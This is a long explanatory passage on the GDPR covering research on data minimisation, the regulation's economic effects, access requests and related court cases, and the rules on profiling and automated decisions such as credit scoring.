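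On a dataset from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, the best algorithm kept 18.75% of the entries with a 2% loss in accuracy, or 6.25% with a 5% loss. When the researchers ran an algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, no two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%. Many different sets of data worked equally well, so most of the entries in any one set were replaceable by others, which is awkward for a strict reading of "necessary". A regulator can therefore show that a company has too much data without being able to say which data it must delete.

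To measure privacy, the researchers simulated two attacks. In re-identification, the attacker has a person's original record and tries to find the matching one in the minimised dataset. In reconstruction, the attacker guesses the hidden values from the remaining ones, which works because many facts about people are related. For example, an attacker can roughly estimate a person's hidden salary from their job and employer.

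The second dataset in these tests consisted of images of handwritten digits. Most of the algorithms cut it to about a fifth of its size, but the re-identification attack still succeeded almost every time because the remaining pixels formed a distinctive pattern. The bank data had the same problem to a lesser degree. Dropping whole columns, which is like removing a question from a form, did little to prevent re-identification in either dataset. Removing whole records worked better because people whose records have been removed can't be re-identified from the data.

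The test was demanding because the attacker began with an exact copy of the original records, which few real attackers have. It also used handwritten digits, which contain no private information. Minimisation can prevent harms other than re-identification too. For example, without a "Monsieur" or "Madame" on file, a railway clerk cannot treat a passenger differently because of it, even if the clerk knows who the passenger is. Still, the study undermines the assumption that deleting 80% of the data removes about 80% of the risk.

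Ganesh and colleagues also offer a remedy. When they told the algorithm to prefer hiding the features with the most distinctive values, the re-identification risk for the digits fell by more than half with no further loss of accuracy, so the choice of which data to delete can matter more than the amount. The improvement against reconstruction was smaller.

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call the number of features a naive measure of privacy risk and recommend testing how well actual attacks succeed. They also separate methods by what they remove. A hospital that collects records from fewer patients lowers the risk across the population but leaves the remaining patients as exposed as before, whereas one that records age ranges instead of exact ages protects each patient a little. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies this kind of testing to software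 that looks for unusual events in video footage. For each way of reducing the footage, it measures how well the software detects the events and how much private information another model can infer from what is left. An operator can then discard any setting that does worse than another on both measures.

Staab and colleagues also point out in their survey that it matters when data are reduced. If a patient's phone blurs the data before sending them, the hospital never has the full version, whereas if the hospital trims the data after receiving them, a thief who breaks in before then gets everything. Biega, Leysen and Ganesh all start from complete records because they have to know what the data contribute before they can decide what to delete. A controller could do the same with a small sample and then collect less from everyone else, which would fit Article 25 better than gathering everything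 first. It is less clear whether a controller could do this for the huge collections that train today's AI models.

### What the GDPR did to trackers, consumers and apps

Economists have studied how much data companies collected and kept after the GDPR began to apply. Their studies cannot isolate the effect of the minimisation rule, because the consent rules, the threat of fines and the rest of the regulation took effect on the same day.

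The GDPR's effect was easiest to observe on websites. Most sites load code from outside vendors that sell advertising, measure traffic or provide other services, and many of these vendors receive data about the visitor. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 of the most popular sites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of companies owned by Facebook and Google.

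Johnson and colleagues report that both changes had disappeared in the aggregate by the end of 2018, although they persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* tracked more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and also found fewer connections to outside vendors, especially connections involving personal data. Connections fell even on sites with audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not bind. In this study too, Google gained market share. Fewer companies were therefore receiving data about each visitor, but a larger share of that data went to companies that already held a great deal of data about people.

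Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), studied an intermediary that collects data for much of the online travel industry. The GDPR reduced the number of consumers it observed by 12.5%. It could track the remaining consumers for longer, and their average value to advertisers rose. One explanation is that privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, so the intermediary kept recording them as new people. After the GDPR they could refuse tracking altogether. The intermediary no longer had data on them, but its records of everyone else were cleaner, which made up for some of the lost revenue.

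The effect on apps seems to have been more drastic. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and find that the number of new apps fell by half. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* cites the drop in new apps as evidence that innovation has slowed. The worry is reasonable, since nobody can tell in advance which apps will be useful. But a tally of apps counts an abandoned torch app the same as a popular map, and it does not measure how much personal data either of them collected.

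### Less storage, and the origin of the "20%"

The broadest evidence comes from cloud computing, where companies rent storage and processing power from a large provider. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses one such provider's usage records to compare about 16,000 firms operating only in the EU with a similar number operating only in the US. It matches firms by industry and previous cloud use, and checks that the two groups followed similar trends before May 2018.

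In the second year after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 25.7% less data and did 15.4% less computing than expected from the American trend. (The paper reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages; an exact conversion gives about 23% and 14%.) The storage gap was largest among manufacturers. Firms did not necessarily delete data, because the gap would also appear if European firms' storage grew more slowly than American firms'.

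If companies had deleted only files that nobody used, they would have had little reason to cut their computing as they did. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms gave up data they had been using. This is slightly at odds with the laboratory results, in which a system could often lose most of its data and perform almost as well, but firms under legal pressure may not cut the least useful data first.

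The records give the volume of data in gigabytes but not its content, so a factory's machine readings count the same as its customer files. They also come from one cloud provider, and a firm could have moved its data elsewhere. However, the researchers found similar results for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. The researchers left out multinationals, whose data fall only partly under the GDPR.

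The same study produced a number that has become popular in European politics. In a September 2025 speech published by the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with their American peers. He used the figure to support a point about legal uncertainty over training AI models on public web data.

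The 20% comes from the first version of the paper, from February 2024. Demirer and colleagues inferred it from changes in firms' mix of storage and computing, not from companies' bills. When storage becomes more expensive, firms use less of it for each hour of computing, and the strength of this reaction can be estimated from ordinary price changes. After 2018, European firms shifted away from storage more than prices could explain. The researchers treated the unexplained part as a hidden cost of the GDPR, including security, record-keeping and the risk of penalties after a data breach.

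In a simplified version of the calculation, the ratio of computing to storage is proportional to the relative cost of storage raised to the power σ, the elasticity of substitution, which the researchers put between 0.32 and 0.44. If σ is 0.4 and the ratio rises by 8% while cloud prices and everything else stay the same, the hidden cost λ must satisfy (1 + λ)^0.4 = 1.08. This gives a λ of about 0.21, meaning that firms are behaving as though storage had become about 21% more expensive.

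The inference assumes that each firm's underlying technology stayed the same and that European industries would otherwise have followed American trends. In the February 2026 revision, the estimate is 22.4% on average and 28.1% for software firms. The estimate is about twice as high for the smallest firms as for the largest.

However, storage is a small part of what firms spend. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the increase raised the combined cost of storage and computing by 3.9%, and total variable production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry. Across the European industries in the study, this adds up to €18.1 billion a year. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, or the cost of products companies never developed. Their main comparison also stops in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the 20% figure does not measure what the GDPR costs a company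 that trains AI models on data from the web.

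## Transparency: privacy notices and the right to see stored data

Marta cannot judge whether the shoe app keeps more data than it needs unless she knows what it keeps. The GDPR gives her two ways to find out. Articles 12 to 14 oblige the company to inform her without being asked, usually in a privacy notice. Article 15 lets her ask what data the company holds about her and get a copy. The notice describes how the company handles customers' data in general, and the answer to her request should contain her own records, so she can check one against the other.

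### What a notice must cover

Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to find, in clear and plain language. Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data directly from them. The shoe company must tell Marta who it is, why it wants her data and on which legal basis, who will receive the data, whether the data will leave the EU and how long the company will keep it. It must also tell her what her rights are, including the right to complain to an authority, and whether she has to provide the data. For some automated decisions it must explain the logic involved, a duty that now has its own case law.

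The company must give her all this when it collects the data. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell her before it starts, even if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The only exception in Article 13 is for information she already has.

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from a source other than the person, such as another company, a public register or a website. The controller must then also tell the person what kinds of data it obtained and where they came from. It must do so within a month, or earlier if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then.

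Article 14 has more exceptions. The controller need not inform people if a law expressly requires it to obtain or disclose the data and protects their interests, if professional secrecy applies, or if informing them would be impossible, involve disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aims of the processing. The exception for disproportionate effort is easier to claim the more people a company collects data about. A shop that buys 300 addresses can easily write to everyone, but a company that copies millions of web pages may have no way of contacting the people on them. The company must still protect them in other ways, for example by publishing the information, but people who have never heard of the company are unlikely to look for it.

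### A request, from the form to the files

Suppose Marta asks the shoe company for her data. She does not have to give a reason, and the first copy is free. The company must reply without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many requests, but it must tell her within the first month. Along with the copy, the company should tell her why it uses her data, who receives it, how long it will be stored or how that period is decided, and where the company got any data that did not come from her.

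People can run into problems before they have even sent a request for their data. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's request form was "located deep within the app", SecurityWeek reports. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, tested seven large services with two long-standing personal accounts. At Microsoft they struggled to find the form and waited for emailed security codes that never arrived.

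The company then has to check that the request comes from Marta. A lax check may send her records to a stranger, while an overly strict one may make her give up or hand over even more data. *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), an audit of 341 controllers, found that almost half of those that handled a request had security flaws that could compromise the user's privacy. Companies have also been too strict. In an experiment described in *Let My Data Go* (2026), researchers offered only an IP address as proof of identity, and every company refused.

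In the 2020 audit, the researchers could not obtain any data from 36% of the websites. Controllers that handled the request took 16.4 days on average, and 88.6% of them met the deadline. *Let My Data Go* reviews earlier studies of websites and businesses, in which response rates ranged from 55% to 93%.

Smaller services seem to do much worse. *RADS-Checker* (2024) tested 200 apps from each of two Android app stores and got a copy of the data from only 17% in one store and about 19% in the other. Requests by web form succeeded most often, at 29%, and requests by email least often, at 13%. The researchers also compared the copies with the data they had observed the apps collecting. Every copy from one store had gaps, and only one of the 34 copies from the other (2.94%) was complete.

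If the shoe company does answer, Marta may have to download her file quickly. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024), a guide to collecting such files for research, warns that some controllers offer the download for only a few days, after which the user must start again. Others send the data on paper.

The person who requested the data then has to make sense of the files. One response Pöhn and Gruschka received from Amazon had 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to guide the reader. The files did show that Amazon had kept search terms for the whole life of the account, and one user who seldom opened the apps found about 20 location entries per day. Amazon's shopping profiles for both users contained "female" and "shoes", although one user is a man.

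Finally, Marta cannot easily tell whether anything is missing. Pöhn and Gruschka found omissions only because they made the same requests in 2018 and 2023 and compared the answers. Amazon's 2023 answer contained 44 files that were not in the first one, even though they held data from 2018 or earlier. Apple had also left out old data the first time.

To check whether platforms provide complete data, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, had automated accounts watch short videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, in about 30 sessions on each, and recorded what the accounts did. They then requested the accounts' data and compared it with the recordings. TikTok's files contained every video and YouTube's contained 99.5% of them. Instagram's files listed what the accounts had seen in the main feed. For the "reels" feed, they included the likes but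 left out the videos.

Article 15 requires companies to give the purposes, recipients and storage periods together with the data, but none of the three platforms did. YouTube supplied a user's viewing history since joining, TikTok usually supplied about six months of it, and Instagram supplied no more than two weeks. Without a stated storage period, users cannot tell whether Instagram deletes data early, as the minimisation principle would encourage, or keeps more than it shows.

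### Named recipients and faithful copies

The GDPR's wording was unclear about how much detail an answer to an access request needs. Article 15 entitles people to know "the recipients or categories of recipient", and companies preferred to give categories. An Austrian man asked the postal company Österreichische Post who had received his data. It first told him only that it offered data to trading partners for marketing. During the court proceedings it added that its customers included mail-order firms, IT companies, charities and political parties, according to the CJEU's summary of the case.

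In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), case C-154/21, the CJEU decided that RW was entitled to the names of the recipients of his data. According to Baker McKenzie's *Court of Justice of the European Union confirms individuals have the right*, a controller may withhold the names only if it shows that it cannot identify the recipients or that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. People need the names to know which company to ask to correct or delete their data. The ruling also means that a controller has to record where it sends data, because it cannot reconstruct the list years later.

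Four months later, the Court ruled on what "copy" means in case C-487/21. A man had asked an Austrian credit agency for the emails and database extracts that contained his data, and it had sent him a summary. The Court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. According to the ruling, as quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, people can obtain extracts from documents or even whole documents if these are "essential" for exercising their rights. So if an employee at the shoe company has marked Marta's account "refuse refunds", she may need the email that explains why in order to dispute it. If the email mentions other customers, the company may have to black out their names. But she cannot demand every document that mentions her when the data make sense on their own.

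### When a request is abusive

Answering requests for data costs money, and a company that mishandles one may have to pay compensation. Some people may make requests in order to claim it. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed damages. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

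The GDPR lets a controller refuse "excessive" requests, and the German court asked whether a person's first request could be excessive. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), it can be if the controller proves that the person intended to create grounds for compensation, not to find out about the processing or check whether it is lawful. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence. The Court also held that claimants must show that they actually suffered damage, and that they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. It left the decision about this man to the German court.

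Companies may be tempted to use the ruling against any inconvenient customer. The datenschutz notizen article *When access requests become abusive* warns against this and predicts that the threshold will be hard to meet. A person who really wants to know what data a company holds about them is not abusing the right just because the answer might help in a lawsuit. The Court had already ruled in 2023 that a dental patient could get a first copy of his records free and without giving reasons, even though he suspected malpractice. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would allow refusals on broader grounds.

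### What drivers learned about Uber

Ride-hailing drivers have made some of the most ambitious use of the right of access, because an app determines which trips they get and what they earn. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group, helps them request their data and combine the answers. Uber and its competitor Ola, which both have companies in Amsterdam, argued in court there that this collective use was an abuse. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court disagreed, and that an intention to use the data against the platforms in court did not change its view.

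In another dispute, Uber deactivated the accounts of six British drivers over alleged fraud. When the drivers asked for details, Uber sent a PDF with a general description of their data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that this was not enough, because drivers must be able to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, and that October it had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)).

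Regulators acted on a separate complaint, which a French human rights group had filed for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023, according to CNIL's *UBER* (2024). Uber had provided data in an inaccessible format and information in English. It had also made its request form hard to find and been too vague about how long it kept data. Uber told Reuters that the authority had found only a few "low impact" issues, which it had since fixed, and had dismissed most of the drivers' claims. The same complaint later led to two much larger fines on other grounds.

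Researchers learned more from the drivers' files by combining them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who have the same right of access under UK law. Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and it forbids them to ask.

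But the fares were still in the responses to access requests. Each response had 40 to 45 files and no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. For the year before dynamic pricing, the fare field no longer contained the passenger's price, so they had to leave that year out of their calculation of Uber's share.

They found that Uber still kept 25% on average, as it had said publicly, but its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. It took a larger share of expensive trips, so the amount left after paying the driver, from which Uber has to cover its other costs, grew by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. Of the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour.

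The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. Causation is less of a problem for the figures on Uber's share, because they come from Uber's own records of fares and payments.

Drivers are now using this kind of data to claim money. In a collective action against Uber, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera, based on trip data from access requests. Oxera estimates an average loss of £5,337 a year for the two thirds of drivers in its British dataset who earned less, and €7,508 for the 48% who earned less in its Dutch dataset. These are the claimant's figures, and MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit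 over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

### More words and more banners

Privacy notices became more common and much longer when the GDPR took effect. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019) monitored more than 6,500 popular websites across the EU. By late May 2018, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and nearly three quarters of the sites that already had one had recently updated it. The average policy had grown from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603. Cookie banners had spread from about 46% of sites in January 2018 to 62%.

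Large companies write far more than that. In Pöhn and Gruschka's study, the policies of Amazon and Apple had about 4,000 words each, LinkedIn's 6,000, Facebook's 13,000, Google's 14,000, WhatsApp's 16,000 and Microsoft's 44,000. Reading all seven at 240 words a minute would take about seven hours. Most of the policies did not state how long the companies keep users' data.

Privacy notices are hard to make both short and complete. When Karnam and colleagues asked 400 people in four EU countries what the words in Article 12 meant, many took "concise" to mean leaving out less important details and "transparent" to mean disclosing everything. A company can put the main points first and let readers click for the rest, but it then decides what counts as a main point.

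Cookie banners pose a further problem because they ask for a decision as well as giving information. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 British websites that used the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance.

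The researchers then showed different designs to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference. The sample was small, but the effect of the button was large. It is hard to call consent "informed" if it depends so much on where a button is.

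Fewer people request their data than see banners. About 72% of Karnam's respondents knew about the right of access, but only 29.2% of them had used it. That share is probably higher than in the general population, since the respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and a fifth of those who had requested data had done so for a study. Half of the requesters had been curious, and others wanted to find something specific, such as a song they had once listened to.

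### Who reads all this

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot protect their privacy by managing it themselves. Too many organisations hold data about them, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seem harmless separately. On this view, a notice shifts the burden from the company to the reader. If Marta clicks "accept" without reading 14,000 words, the company can say she knew, and she may blame herself. The evidence on length and banners largely supports Solove, at least for ordinary users.

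Besides Marta, authorities and researchers can read a privacy notice. The notice commits the company in writing, so an authority can compare it with what the company does. An authority can also penalise a company for saying too little, as Ireland's did with WhatsApp in 2021. Researchers can make the same comparison. Pöhn and Gruschka noticed that Meta's policy mentions collecting mouse movements and information about nearby devices, but they could not find some of this in the data they received from Facebook. Journalists also use the right of access. In 2017, under the old directive, Judith Duportail asked the dating app Tinder for her data and wrote in the *Guardian* about the 800 pages it sent her.

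Such readers can help people who never open a notice. The Dutch authority fined Uber over its privacy statement, and the drivers did not each have to study it first. But a human rights group filed the drivers' complaint, and Worker Info Exchange and university researchers worked through their files. Marta's shoe app might never attract such attention, so its notice could stay vague for years.

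## Limits on profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR allows a controller to profile people as long as it has a legal basis and follows the principles of Article 5. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their health, finances, reliability or movements. A bank's estimate of whether Marta will repay a loan fits this definition, as does the shoe app's prediction of her next pair. Article 22 restricts only certain fully automated decisions, but it has "profiling" in its title, which is probably why many people believe that the GDPR bans profiling.

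Marta has an absolute right to object to direct marketing. If she uses it, the company must stop the profiling behind the adverts as well as the adverts themselves. To object to other profiling based on legitimate interests, she has to give her grounds. In its final guidelines on legitimate interests, adopted on 10 November 2026, the EDPB lists direct marketing and fraud prevention among the contexts in which a company may consider this basis, but warns companies not to choose it just because it seems less restrictive than the others.

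### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose Marta applies on a bank's website for a loan of €5,000, and the site turns her down within seconds. These questions show whether the refusal complies with Article 22:

1. Was there a decision about her? Yes, the bank refused the loan.
2. Did automated processing alone produce it? Yes, software checked her application and no employee looked at it.
3. Did it have legal effects for her, or affect her in a similarly significant way? Yes. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A wrong guess about her taste in shoes would not qualify.
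4. Does an exception apply? The bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents.
5. Did the decision rely on special category data? If so, the bank also needs her explicit consent to that use, or a law serving a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards.
6. Can she challenge the result? A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain the safeguards.

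If the answer to question 1, 2 or 3 is no, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. The refusal of Marta's loan meets all three conditions, so the bank needs an exception. It will probably argue that automation is necessary because it cannot offer instant loans without it. That argument is weak if the bank receives 40 applications a day, but stronger if it receives 40,000. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would relax this necessity requirement. Consent is no easier to rely on, because Marta hardly gives it freely if the bank offers no other way to apply.

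Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that this could mean either a ban or a right to object. Under a right to object, the bank could automate every refusal unless the applicant objected. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

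### A score that counts as a decision

The CJEU made that ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

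The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when granting, refusing or ending a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

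Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can produce credit scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The only possible basis for an exception in German law was a provision on scoring, and the German judges had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the judges also had to establish whether the score had been decisive in OQ's case.

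The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Whether an agency falls under Article 22 may therefore depend on how each client uses its scores, which the agency does not control. The refusal rate among applicants with low scores is an imperfect measure of the score's influence, because a careful loan officer might turn most of them down for having low incomes as well. Finding out how much the score matters would require looking at applicants whose scores and other documents support different decisions.

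### The employee who clicks "confirm"

Because Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", a bank may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Wachter and colleagues suggested that even trivial human involvement might be enough. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), objected that this reading would make the rules almost pointless. They cited draft guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, which require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data.

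*SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person approve the outcome, since a credit agency's score can itself be a decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. It is less clear that the ruling helps when the bank calculates the score itself, because the Court was worried about a gap in protection that arises when an agency scores the applicant for a bank.

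Uber drivers in the Netherlands went to court after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases first, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In the April 2023 ruling that also required Uber to give its reasons, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Placing the burden of proof on Uber matters because drivers cannot see what a reviewer did or how long the review took.

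Research on human review has produced mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). That figure doesn't measure how often the software was right, but such a crude system probably needed correcting more often.

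Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's software to display wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Besides the score, the staff had the details of the call and other records to judge by.

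People do not seem to trust software blindly, either. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But the cases were hypothetical and lacked the time pressure of a real office. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and sees only a score and the word "refuse" has little basis for disagreeing, even if she is sceptical.

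### The right to an explanation

Before the GDPR took effect, scholars argued about whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman had asserted in 2016 that it does, without much elaboration. Wachter and colleagues replied by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A bank can explain how its scoring system works in general, including which data it considers and what the scores are for, even before anyone applies. It can explain why an applicant got a particular score, and how much each fact about them counted, only after the decision.

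The 2017 paper "Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." argued that the GDPR guarantees only a general description of how an automated system works, which it called a "right to be informed". The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear in recital 71, which is not binding, but not in Article 22. An earlier draft of the law had included a right to such an explanation, and its removal looked deliberate.

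Selbst and Powles based their case on Articles 13 to 15 instead, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who probably has no technical training. It should at least let her use her rights, for instance to contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They considered the division between general and specific explanations too rigid.

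The Court of Justice addressed the question eight years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract for €10 a month. According to the judgment, a mobile operator had turned down a customer, CK, because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she could not afford the contract. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

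A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached. The controller has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person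 how far different data would have changed the result.

This last idea resembles the "counterfactual" explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed. To see how they work, imagine that Marta's bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points and uses the formula

score = 40 + 3J + 2S − 15M,

where J is her years in her current job, S is her spare monthly income in hundreds of euros, and M is the number of payments she has missed. Marta has been in her job for two years, has €800 to spare and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 40 + 6 + 16 − 15 = 47. The bank could tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, which would have brought her score to 62. If she never missed a payment, she now knows what to dispute.

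But the bank could also truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan after seven years in her job, which would also give her 62 points. She would then learn nothing about the false entry. A counterfactual leaves out most of the calculation, so a person's ability to contest the decision depends on which counterfactual the company picks. The Court's requirement that people understand which of their data the company used should prevent the worst omissions.

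*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely decides the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, used the recital to interpret it, and tied the explanation to what people need to contest a decision. It also expressly included the result, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had thought the GDPR left out. But they correctly argued that any such right would be narrow. The ruling concerns decisions under Article 22, so it does not oblige the shoe app to explain why it showed Marta blue shoes. It also leaves open what a company should do if no short explanation of its model would be accurate. Selbst and Powles accepted that companies may not use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires.

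Under the Court's ruling, an agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The procedure lets someone independent compare the explanation with the real calculation, which CK could not have done, but it may be slow. An Austrian court had found in 2019 that the agency had not given CK adequate information, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what it had to tell her.

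### Sensitive facts in ordinary data

Profiling can reveal things that people never disclosed. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their private interests. The declarations, parts of which an ethics commission published online, named the person's spouse or partner. A name is not special category data, but the name of a man's husband shows his likely sexual orientation. The Court held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

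In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the CJEU applied this approach to browsing. If a social network records that someone visited a gay dating site or filled in a form there, it may be processing special category data, whether or not the inference is correct or intended. If the company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court also counted online orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy as health data, even though customers might be buying for someone else.

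On this reading, the department store that predicted pregnancies from loyalty-card data would probably need its customers' explicit consent. Surnames can also suggest ethnic origin, and a standing order for halal or kosher food can suggest religion, but it would be absurd to require explicit consent before a shop can address a parcel. The cases so far concern data with a fairly direct link to the sensitive fact, and they do not settle how weak a link can be and still count.

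Under a simpler rule in the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling with special category data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and an exception under Article 9, such as the user's explicit consent. The guidelines also say that choosing the posts in someone's feed could count as a decision under Article 22 if it has serious consequences for them.

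### Paying to avoid an advertising profile

Choosing which advert to show someone seldom affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, so the main limit on advertising profiles is the need for a legal basis. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* began when Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining people's Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. The Court examined the legal bases Meta might rely on.

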